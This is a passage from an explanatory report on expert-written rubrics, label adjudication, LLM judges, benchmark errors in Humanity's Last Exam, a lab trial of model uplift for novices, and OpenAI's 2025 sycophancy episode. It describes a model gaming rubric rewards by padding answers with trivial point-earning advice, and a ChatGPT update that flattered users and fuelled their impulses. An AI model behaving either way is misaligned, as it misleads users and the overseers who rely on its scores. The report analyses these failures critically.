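The reward explains this behaviour. The researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about whether someone needs an ambulance, and the reminder is far easier for the model to produce.

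Grouping criteria changes that incentive. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model meets each one half the time, independently of the others. Under a simple sum, meeting a criterion always earns its points. If the group counts only when the answer meets all three, meeting one matters only when the answer also meets the other two, which happens a quarter of the time. The model therefore gains little from meeting the easy criteria if its answer leaves out a decision the group requires.

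No version in the table scored as high as the untrained model on the consensus criteria. Points for separate groups still add up, so extra material still earns points. Shorter answers hardly helped, which suggests that length was more a symptom of the problem than its cause.

This result seems to conflict with Dixit and Hosseini's advice to split bundled criteria into separate items. Splitting gives fair credit for a partly correct answer, while grouping stops trivial advice from making up for a missed emergency. The better choice depends on whether each requirement is useful without the others. Instructions for using an adrenaline injector are useful even if the answer omits how the patient should lie, but neither makes up for failing to say that someone should call an ambulance. Deciding this takes medical judgment, which physicians can express in a list of weights only by using very large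 numbers.

### Evidence from outside the rubrics

Most of these experiments train a model on checklists and measure its progress with other checklists. Using a different model as the judge guards against one model's errors, but it cannot reveal what all the checklists leave out. The same risk exists even when a model isn't trained on HealthBench. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that it measures the product's progress in health with HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, so their criteria can influence which changes the company keeps.

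Exams with known answers offer only a partial check on rubric training, because they don't measure whether a worried parent would understand the advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 62.6% after the usual rubric training, while the accuracy of a model twice the size hardly changed. Gunjal and colleagues got a better result in science, where rubric training led to scores up to 7% higher on a difficult multiple-choice test than training on a judge's overall marks.

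Doctors' opinions are closer to the aim. Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors try it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work, and they rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate. This suggests that obvious errors are rare. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the figure doesn't show whether the doctors would have preferred another model's answers or their own.

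Blind comparisons are more convincing. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, in complex heart cases. Three specialists compared assessments without knowing which had used AI. They preferred those that cardiologists made with AMIE's help 46.7% of the time and those that cardiologists made alone 32.7% of the time. The trial supports specialists' use of AI, but it did not test whether training on rubrics had improved the system.

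In another randomised trial described there, a language model working alone scored 16% higher than physicians on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, but physicians who could consult a model did no better than those who could not. A high-scoring model may therefore not help patients whose doctors use it.

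## Retinal photographs: whose labels, and how disagreement is settled

HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for judging answers, while the eye doctors in an earlier Google project mainly provided labels. They looked at photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and recorded how badly diabetes had damaged it. The researchers used these labels both to train a model and to judge whether it was right, so it mattered how they handled disagreements between good doctors about the same photograph.

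Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness. People with diabetes need regular screening because early treatment can save their sight. Graders place each eye on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The step from mild to moderate matters most in screening, because most guidelines call for the next check after six months instead of a year once the disease is moderate.

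### Labels from 54 doctors

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network on 128,175 photographs. A panel of 54 American ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded each photograph three to seven times. Much of the earlier software looked for features that experts had specified, such as particular kinds of lesion, but this network learned features from only the pixels and the grades. The doctors therefore had less influence on its inputs than the Illinois pathologists had on those of PLANT/ds, although other doctors had already set the five-step grading scale.

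For the final test, the researchers chose the ophthalmologists who were most consistent when they graded the same photograph more than once. Seven or eight of them graded every photograph, and the majority decided whether the patient needed referral. At its more sensitive setting, the model found 97.5% of the referable cases in one collection and 96.1% in another. It correctly identified about 93% to 94% of the cases that did not need referral.

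Pairs of doctors on the training panel agreed about referral 95.5% of the time on average. Most of the photographs did not call for referral, so this average can be high even if the doctors often disagreed about the rest. For example, two doctors who agree on 90 obviously healthy eyes out of 100 can disagree about half of the other ten and still reach 95%.

### Three specialists discuss their grades

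In a follow-up project at Google, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at these disagreements in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 new photographs separately, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until all three accepted one grade, a procedure known as adjudication. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, without discussion.

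The table covers the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade, with the adjudicated grade treated as correct. The disease was moderate or worse in 210 of them.

| Who graded | Moderate or worse cases found | False alarms among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, individually | 74.6%, 74.4%, 82.1% | 0.9%, 0.7%, 0.7% |
| Majority of the specialists | 88.1% | 0.6% |
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 75.2%, 74.9%, 76.4% | 0.9%, 2.1%, 2.5% |
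| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 1.9% |

Working alone, each specialist missed between 18% and 26% of the cases that all three later agreed on. Their majority vote still missed 25 of the 210 cases (11.9%), and in 22 of these the majority had graded the eye as having no retinopathy. Overall, discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97.

The ophthalmologists individually did about as well as two of the three specialists, even though the specialists had set the standard. Specialist training alone seems to have helped less than discussing the photographs. Nobody asked the ophthalmologists to discuss them, but they might have gained as much from it as the specialists did.

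A specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated one. In 36% the main cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 20% it was an artefact, such as a speck of dust on the lens, which graders usually mistook for disease. In 16% the disagreement was over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

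The discussions also changed what the grades meant. The specialists found that the written definitions were unclear on some points, such as how many haemorrhages make a case severe, and they resolved many disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions. For swelling near the centre of the retina, some had been counting deposits within two disc diameters and others only within one. They disagreed because they were applying different rules, not because either group had overlooked something, and choosing between the rules is part of specifying the objective.

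### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A vote helps when raters make different mistakes. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896.$$

With five such raters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

Now suppose that one photograph in ten has a dust spot that every rater mistakes for bleeding. If each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on eight-ninths of the other photographs. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time and a majority of five 89.0%. Adding more raters can't raise this above 90%, because they all misread the dusty photographs. A single specialist who recognises the dust and is right 92% of the time will do better than a majority vote of any number of these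 raters.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on whether the Google graders missed cases independently. If the three specialists had, their individual results imply that their majority would have found 86.7% of the cases, and it found 88.1%. For the ophthalmologists, the prediction is 84.9% and the result was 83.8%. Many of the misses therefore look like ordinary lapses that another grader has a fair chance of catching.

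But this check cannot detect errors that all three specialists made. They discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so if all three misread one in the same way, the wrong grade entered the reference standard. The dust spots could cause such errors, since Krause and colleagues note that the same artefacts recurred across many images.

When graders share an error, sometimes only a different instrument can correct it. Doctors generally need a scan or a stereoscopic image to diagnose swelling of the central retina properly. Graders working from flat photographs look for nearby deposits as a proxy, which adding more graders doesn't improve. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, instead took the grades from scans and trained a model to predict them from photographs.

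If raters make different mistakes, a project can often replace one expensive rater with several cheaper ones. Expertise in labelling is most valuable when non-experts all tend to make the same mistake.

### What 3,737 careful labels did

Adjudication takes too long to use on a large training set. Krause and colleagues trained their new model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades, and had specialists adjudicate only 3,737 others. They used the adjudicated set for tuning, which means comparing versions of the model to choose settings such as input image size.

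Image size shows why careful labels helped. The earlier model used photographs shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, at which size a microaneurysm could cover one pixel or less. At 779 by 779, it covers about seven pixels. The researchers measured the benefit with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

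When models were scored against the specialists' majority vote, larger images improved the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease by less than 0.01. Against the adjudicated grades, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. The vote had missed many faint signs of disease, so a model that learned to find them scored little better. An engineer who relied on the vote might have concluded that larger images were not worth the extra computation.

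The finished model's AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, up from 0.942 for the earlier model. It missed 6 of the 210 cases, compared with 25 for the specialists' vote, but raised 123 false alarms, compared with the vote's 10. The researchers had deliberately made the model sensitive, which suits a screening test.

Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of the improvement. But the new model also had about 13 times as many training photographs and a newer type of network, and they do not report an otherwise identical model tuned on majority votes. The result for image size is the clearest evidence that the careful labels mattered, because only the labels used to judge the models changed. It also suggests using cheaper labels to fit the model and saving scarce specialists for the labels used to decide which model is better.

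### How the systems perform in clinics

Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. The system recognised 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases as such and graded the rest as moderate, which still led to a referral. It was weakest on poor photographs, 20.9% of which it could not grade for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for the doctors.

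Some of the researchers were Google employees. The sample left out photographs on which three ophthalmologists could not reach a consensus, and those are probably the hardest to grade, so the accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. An independent test in remote Western Australia, *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), found that Google's system caught all 39 referable images and correctly cleared 94.8% of the others, but only 94 people took part.

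*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared the system with the graders in Thailand's national screening programme on 25,326 of the programme's images. The system found 97% of referable cases and the graders found 74%, but the graders raised slightly fewer false alarms. An international panel of retina specialists had adjudicated the correct grades.

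Other companies' systems vary more. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight of them on about 200,000 screening visits in London. They had invited Google, but its system was not among the eight. The systems found 83.7% to 98.7% of referable cases and flagged 4.3% to 61.4% of the visits at which graders saw no disease. Every system found at least 95.8% of cases of proliferative disease.

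The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four systems in Tanzania. Three found all 93 proliferative cases and the fourth missed one, but detection of referable disease in general ranged from 83.9% to 93.7%. The systems differ most near the referral threshold, where human graders also have the most trouble. Part of that variation arises because each company chose its own threshold, and more accurate labels would not determine how many unnecessary referrals a clinic should accept.

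### Specialists and a model judge

A microaneurysm is either there or not, whatever the graders think, so they can all be wrong about it. Raters of written answers can share misconceptions in the same way, although it is harder to say what makes one piece of dietary advice better than another.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists and prepared 25 requests for each field. Each request had one answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5. The specialists chose the better answer to each request, and so did GPT-4, acting as a judge. Ten lay people per field later judged the same pairs of answers. The table shows how often they agreed; guessing would give 50%.

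| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Specialists with the judge | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists with the judge told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with the judge told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The judge agreed with lay people more often than specialists agreed with one another. Telling it to act as an expert moved it slightly towards the specialists, but with 25 requests, a change of four points is only one request. The same instruction reduced its agreement with the psychologists about which answer was clearer from 70% to 40%.

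The written explanations suggest that the judge tended to mistake detail for clarity, whereas the specialists worried about overwhelming a client. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often failed to flag such problems.

Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the judge resembled lay people because developers had trained it mostly on lay people's preferences. If so, a team that checks its judge against more lay raters will get reassuring results but won't find the errors that the judge and the raters share. Checking it against a few dietitians would be more informative than checking it against many lay people. However, the models are now old, and the researchers measured agreement, not whether clients did better when they followed the specialists' preferred advice.

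### Expert labels in training

Whether specialists' preferences make better training data is a separate question, and controlled comparisons are hard to find. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes more than 40,000 preferences from pools of specialist annotators. Reward models trained on these preferences scored 82.4% on one benchmark and 73.7% on another, about ten points above the best earlier models. The collection also covered a wide range of tasks and languages, with answers from 17 models, so the gain cannot be attributed to the specialists alone.

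Specialists may matter more as models improve. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and only labels of the highest quality can improve them further. A reward model that is right more often than its raters will mostly learn their mistakes from new labels, unless those mistakes are random enough to average out.

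A project with both kinds of rater can also give their votes different weights. If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $p$ is

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This gives a weight of 1.39 to a rater who is right 80% of the time and 2.94 to one who is right 95% of the time. The more accurate rater should therefore outvote two raters who are right 80% of the time, but not three.

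*REALM* (2026) points out that most projects usually take a majority vote before training and discard the record of who gave which label. Its own method keeps that record and accounts for each annotator's expertise while fitting the model. It doesn't need a set of trusted answers, which saves the work of collecting them, but it must then estimate reliability from the labels themselves. A lone dietitian among lay people who share a misconception could therefore appear unreliable.

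### Experts who change their scores

Even the right experts may not provide one stable standard. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a model imitate nine experts who had scored patent-based business proposals. The experts, three language technology researchers and six people working in the IT industry, scored six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

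The researchers counted how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave exactly the same score as each expert. Without any information about the expert, it matched one 33.8% of the time and another only 2.3%. Training on a few of each expert's scores generally helped, but by very different amounts.

They also edited a model's weights directly, first using only the expert's professional background and then adding the scoring criteria the expert had written down. Adding the criteria lowered the match for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. It made no difference for one expert and slightly improved the match for another. When the experts' explanations of sample scores were added too, the match was worse for seven experts than with background alone.

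Lin and colleagues conclude that much of the experts' judgment is tacit, which the gap between the pathologists' stated rules and their diagnoses also suggested. But the experts wrote their criteria after the original scoring, so they may have been explaining their decisions in hindsight. The editing technique was designed for changing facts, and a larger model might have used the criteria better by simply reading them. Human-written criteria helped the judges in RubricBench a great deal, but those criteria described what a good answer to one particular request needed, not how a person generally scores.

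After editing, the model matched the expert's score an average of 36.4% of the time for technical validity, but only 4.1% for innovativeness. A rate this low suggests that the model consistently scored innovativeness too high or too low, which a simple correction might have fixed.

About three months later, the researchers asked experts to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% went up by one point, and 25% went down by one. Those percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how often experts change their minds. But if an expert matches her own earlier scores less than half the time, there is little reason to expect a model to match them much more often.

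### Whether to remove disagreement

It was largely right to treat disagreement about the retinal photographs as noise. When one specialist pointed out a microaneurysm that the others had missed, they could look again and see it, so a label that kept the original disagreement would have been less accurate.

Lin and colleagues take nearly the opposite view about their business proposals, arguing that experts can apply different but reasonable standards and that a model should represent the range of opinion instead of one correct score. A vote can hide that range. Suppose 60% of patients prefer a short answer about their medicine and 40% prefer a detailed one. If 101 patients chosen at random vote, the short answer wins about 98% of the time. A model trained on such votes would learn to write short answers for everyone, and the labels would not show that 40% of patients wanted more detail.

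How to handle disagreement depends partly on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority to decide. If raters stand in for the designers, a rater who departs from the designers' intention has made an error. If they provide evidence, their disagreement can be useful, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. If they have authority, as patients might over how much detail they receive, settling disagreement by majority vote means choosing whose wishes count.

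Developers have not always chosen explicitly between these roles. In a 2022 project, researchers at Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreeing with anyone. The researchers hoped that this variety would bring the wisdom of the crowd. Voting tends to correct scattered errors, but not misconceptions that most crowdworkers share.

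Discussion can help show why raters disagree. If they agree once someone points to the evidence, one of them had made a mistake, but if they agree once someone clarifies the question, the instructions were at fault. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test that includes questions about images, the researchers paid expert annotators $250 an hour, who still often disagreed. After several rounds of clearer instructions, the share of unanimous verdicts on whether an answer was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

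Lin and colleagues did not bring their experts together to discuss their answers, so some of what they describe as diversity may be due to inconsistency or vague instructions. But discussion is also an imperfect test, because people sometimes give way to a confident or senior colleague, so each rater's first answer is worth keeping along with the agreed one.

When raters still disagree after seeing the same evidence and understanding the question the same way, another vote will not help much. If two pharmacists agree on the facts about a drug but not on whether a patient taking it should ring today, they probably differ over how many unnecessary calls are worth one prevented emergency. The hospital has to set that number before anyone can say which label is wrong.

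## Humanity's Last Exam and a laboratory trial: what experts add to evaluation

The retina specialists in Google's project discussed every disputed photograph until they agreed on a grade. Few tests of AI systems are checked that carefully. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions released in January 2025, was written by specialists, but the specialists who reviewed the questions were expected to do much less.

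The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI organised the exam. Leading models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper.

### How specialists wrote and reviewed the questions

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers invited specialists to submit questions with short, checkable answers and to explain each answer. Contributors competed for prizes from a $500,000 fund, and anyone whose question was accepted could become a co-author.

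Before a question reached a reviewer, the organisers' system tested it on several leading models. A question with a free-form answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if only one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. People made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test.

Reviewers with graduate training then rated the questions, and the organisers chose the final set from those with good reviews. The instructions called for an "objectively correct, univocal answer". But reviewers did not have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

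When the models failed a question, either it was hard for them or the contributor's answer was wrong. Only a careful reviewer could tell which, and five minutes is little time to check an advanced claim in someone else's subfield.

### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed puzzling questions when it tested its agents on the exam. It had biologists and chemists use its search tools to help compare the answers and explanations with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the text-only questions in these fields had wrong or misleading answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed work, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

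One exam question was how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the exam's answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the American pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring immediate use of ampules, and an independent expert agreed. A hospital pharmacist might well have caught the mistake.

Another question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, predictions suggest it would be a solid, and published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. FutureHouse also objected that the question was trivia and not research-level science, which is a separate complaint because a trivia question can have a correct answer.

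The organisers responded with a new review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. For the whole public set, the disagreement rate was 15.4%. The organisers said such disagreement was normal for difficult tests and noted that physicians often disagree about complex cases.

This is only a partial defence, because each exam question was supposed to have one indisputable answer. An answer that conflicts with the literature may still be right, though, since papers can be mistaken or out of date. The share of faulty answers in these subjects is uncertain, but even the organisers' lower estimate is large for a test on which models may differ by a point or two.

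### How the filter concentrates mistakes

This can happen even when contributors are careful. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to only 50. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter removes 760 and leaves 190. The models rarely give the same wrong answer as the contributor, so all 50 faulty questions stay in. They make up 21% of the remaining 240 questions.

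In general, if $f$ is the share of faulty questions submitted and $a$ is the share of sound questions that the filter removes, the share of faulty questions afterwards is

$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-a)}.$$

If better models solve 95% of the sound questions, the share of faulty questions in the test rises from 21% to 51%, even though the contributors are as accurate as before. A test built this way therefore needs more checking as models improve. In the example with 240 questions, reviewers would have to find and remove 40 of the 50 faulty ones to get back to the original rate of 5%.

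Only about 19% of the attempts on the real exam got past the models. If 5% of all attempts had contained a wrong answer and all of those had passed, they would have made up about 27% of the questions sent to reviewers. This is a rough illustration, because contributors could revise a question and try again, and nobody knows the original error rate. But it shows that specialists could produce an error rate like the one FutureHouse reported without being wrong very often.

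RubricBench may have a milder form of the same problem. It selected some pairs of answers because judge models had reasoned badly about them, which could also have brought in more pairs where the human preference was mistaken.

### Corrected versions

FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks, and the organisers started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating. Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, revised the exam more extensively. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *HLE-Verified* that outside specialists examined each question, answer and explanation. Models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers looked for questions where the models' answers strongly disagreed with the official one. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs to faulty questions, and another group of experts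 chose the final wording.

They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, though some revisions changed only the explanation, which is not scored. They left the other 689 marked as uncertain, because experts disagreed or because settling them required knowledge or sources the team did not have.

The table shows scores on the text-only questions in early 2026. The last two columns cover only those whose wording or answer had changed.

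| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

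For most models, the gain on the whole exam was about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the text questions must have had their wording or answer changed. Some of these changes only repaired notation, so not all of these questions had wrong answers.

The corrections raised the scores of all six of these models but did not change their ranking. The faults therefore mattered more for estimates of a model's knowledge than for comparisons between models.

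Models that check an exam miss any mistake they share with the official answer, just as the retina specialists would miss any mistake they all made, because they discussed only the photographs they had graded differently. For example, FutureHouse found that AI research tools often repeated the exam's answer about ampules, apparently because a slide from a pharmacy board's meeting was easy to misread.

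Some corrections are also debatable. One question concerned a method for speeding up a language model, in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the second would accept a draft if the two were identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips can round the same calculation differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, reasoning that the question was about the theory. An engineer who had seen the method run might prefer the original answer, so the question needed clearer wording as well as a checked answer.

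The original exam is no longer a standard measure of the leading models. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed it among "legacy evaluations". The firm's index of model performance instead used HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Checking every answer makes a test more accurate, but it does not establish the test's validity, which is how well it measures what people use it to judge. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on their exam would not by itself show that a model could do research independently.

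Validity matters a great deal when people use written tests to judge danger. Biosecurity researchers worry that models could help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that have harmful uses. Models have done well on written biology tests and have outperformed experts on some. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

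Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

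Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals and safety training but did not tell them how to reach the goals. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the developers' usual safety classifiers, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the results.

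The main measure was whether a participant completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. Nor was there a significant difference on any individual task when the researchers counted everyone who had started. Growing cells came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% with models and 55.3% without.

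### Why the written tests looked more alarming

A written test requires only the right words, while laboratory work also requires keeping equipment sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues add that specialists write most test questions, in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong reply.

Novices' trouble with questioning the models is probably not the whole explanation, because novices also questioned the models in the computer-based tasks and gained a lot. But the two projects had different participants and tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of practical work. Some failures in the laboratory also came from ordinary mistakes by the models. In one core task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, a fault that an improved written test could have revealed.

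Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had access to models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any other resource, including any single model. A video of someone handling cells may show some of what that person could not easily put into words.

### Specialists who asked the right question and misjudged the answer

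Domain knowledge gave reason to suspect that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Anyone who has trained a new student at the bench has seen this. Hong and colleagues also consulted specialists in virology and biosecurity about the trial's design.

The same kind of knowledge was much less useful for predicting the outcome. In a survey before the results came in, subject specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The researchers had assumed 18.8% and 40.4% when planning the trial. They also expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one.

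Meehl's successors similarly found that specialists could notice what mattered and still combine it badly into a prediction. In the laboratory trial, specialists' opinions about the danger alone would have been very inaccurate, and specialists were more useful in helping to design a measurement that could prove them wrong.

### What the trial leaves open

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if they had tripled them.

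Other results suggest that models gave some help. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough that a government would want to know about it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it counts for less than the main result.

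The models are also out of date. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 partway through. Models released since then are far more capable, and people have had more practice using them. The trial is good evidence that scores on written tests can overstate how much models help in practice, but not that a current model would help as little.

### More questions or a different test

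A short calculation shows why writing better questions cannot solve a problem of validity. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between what people know about laboratory work and how well they do it, and let $q$ be the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in knowledge. If the remaining variation is random, the correlation between test scores and practical skill is

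$$r = \rho \sqrt{q}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.40 and $q$ is 0.80 (both invented values), $r$ is 0.36. Correcting every faulty question and adding thousands of new ones could bring $q$ close to 1, but $r$ would not exceed 0.40. Raising $r$ above that would require testing something closer to the skill itself.

More data can therefore replace specialists who write questions more easily than it can replace those who judge validity. More reviewers, or more time for each one, would have removed many of the exam's mistakes. Models already help find errors, and in parts of mathematics a computer can check a proof without a specialist's opinion. The 689 uncertain questions show that the replacement is far from complete. As models improve, writing questions they cannot answer also takes rarer knowledge.

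It is less clear whether models could replace the specialists who judge a test's validity. If asked to criticise a written biology test, a current model would probably point out that the test doesn't measure practical skill, because researchers have often published that objection. Neither project compared specialists' criticisms of a test with those of a model or a layperson.

People can also notice some threats to validity without specialist knowledge. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google asked 18 models simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on groups of four related questions. An ordinary user who relies on a model every day could recognize that this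 consistency matters.

Specialists probably have the greatest advantage when the difference between the test and the real task is specific to their field. A general critic can say that laboratory work involves practical skill, but it takes someone with laboratory experience to say which skills a beginner will lack and what result would show that the beginner has learned them. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Testing another 153 participants on the same tasks would not show how much these omissions affect the trial's validity.

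## ChatGPT in 2025: testers' warnings about flattery and clinicians' definitions of distress

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's testers thought a new version of ChatGPT behaved oddly. The company's measurements looked good, so it released the version anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Six months later OpenAI reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped it decide how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress and check whether it responded that way. Neither episode was an experiment, but both involved a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

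### How the update came to flatter people

AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

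OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users can also favour an answer because it agrees with them. This and other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

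A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. An honest answer earns 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from user feedback, while a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has the remaining $1 - w$, the total rewards are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once $w$ is above one third. If two changes each add 0.2 to $w$, an engineer who tests them separately will see the honest answer score higher both times, but a model trained with both changes will learn to flatter.

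### The tests and the testers

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and other skills. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide and health. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. Finally, experienced model designers talked to the model, which staff called a "vibe check". These testers specialized in how ChatGPT ought to behave rather than in psychology.

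The automated tests and the A/B test both looked good. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

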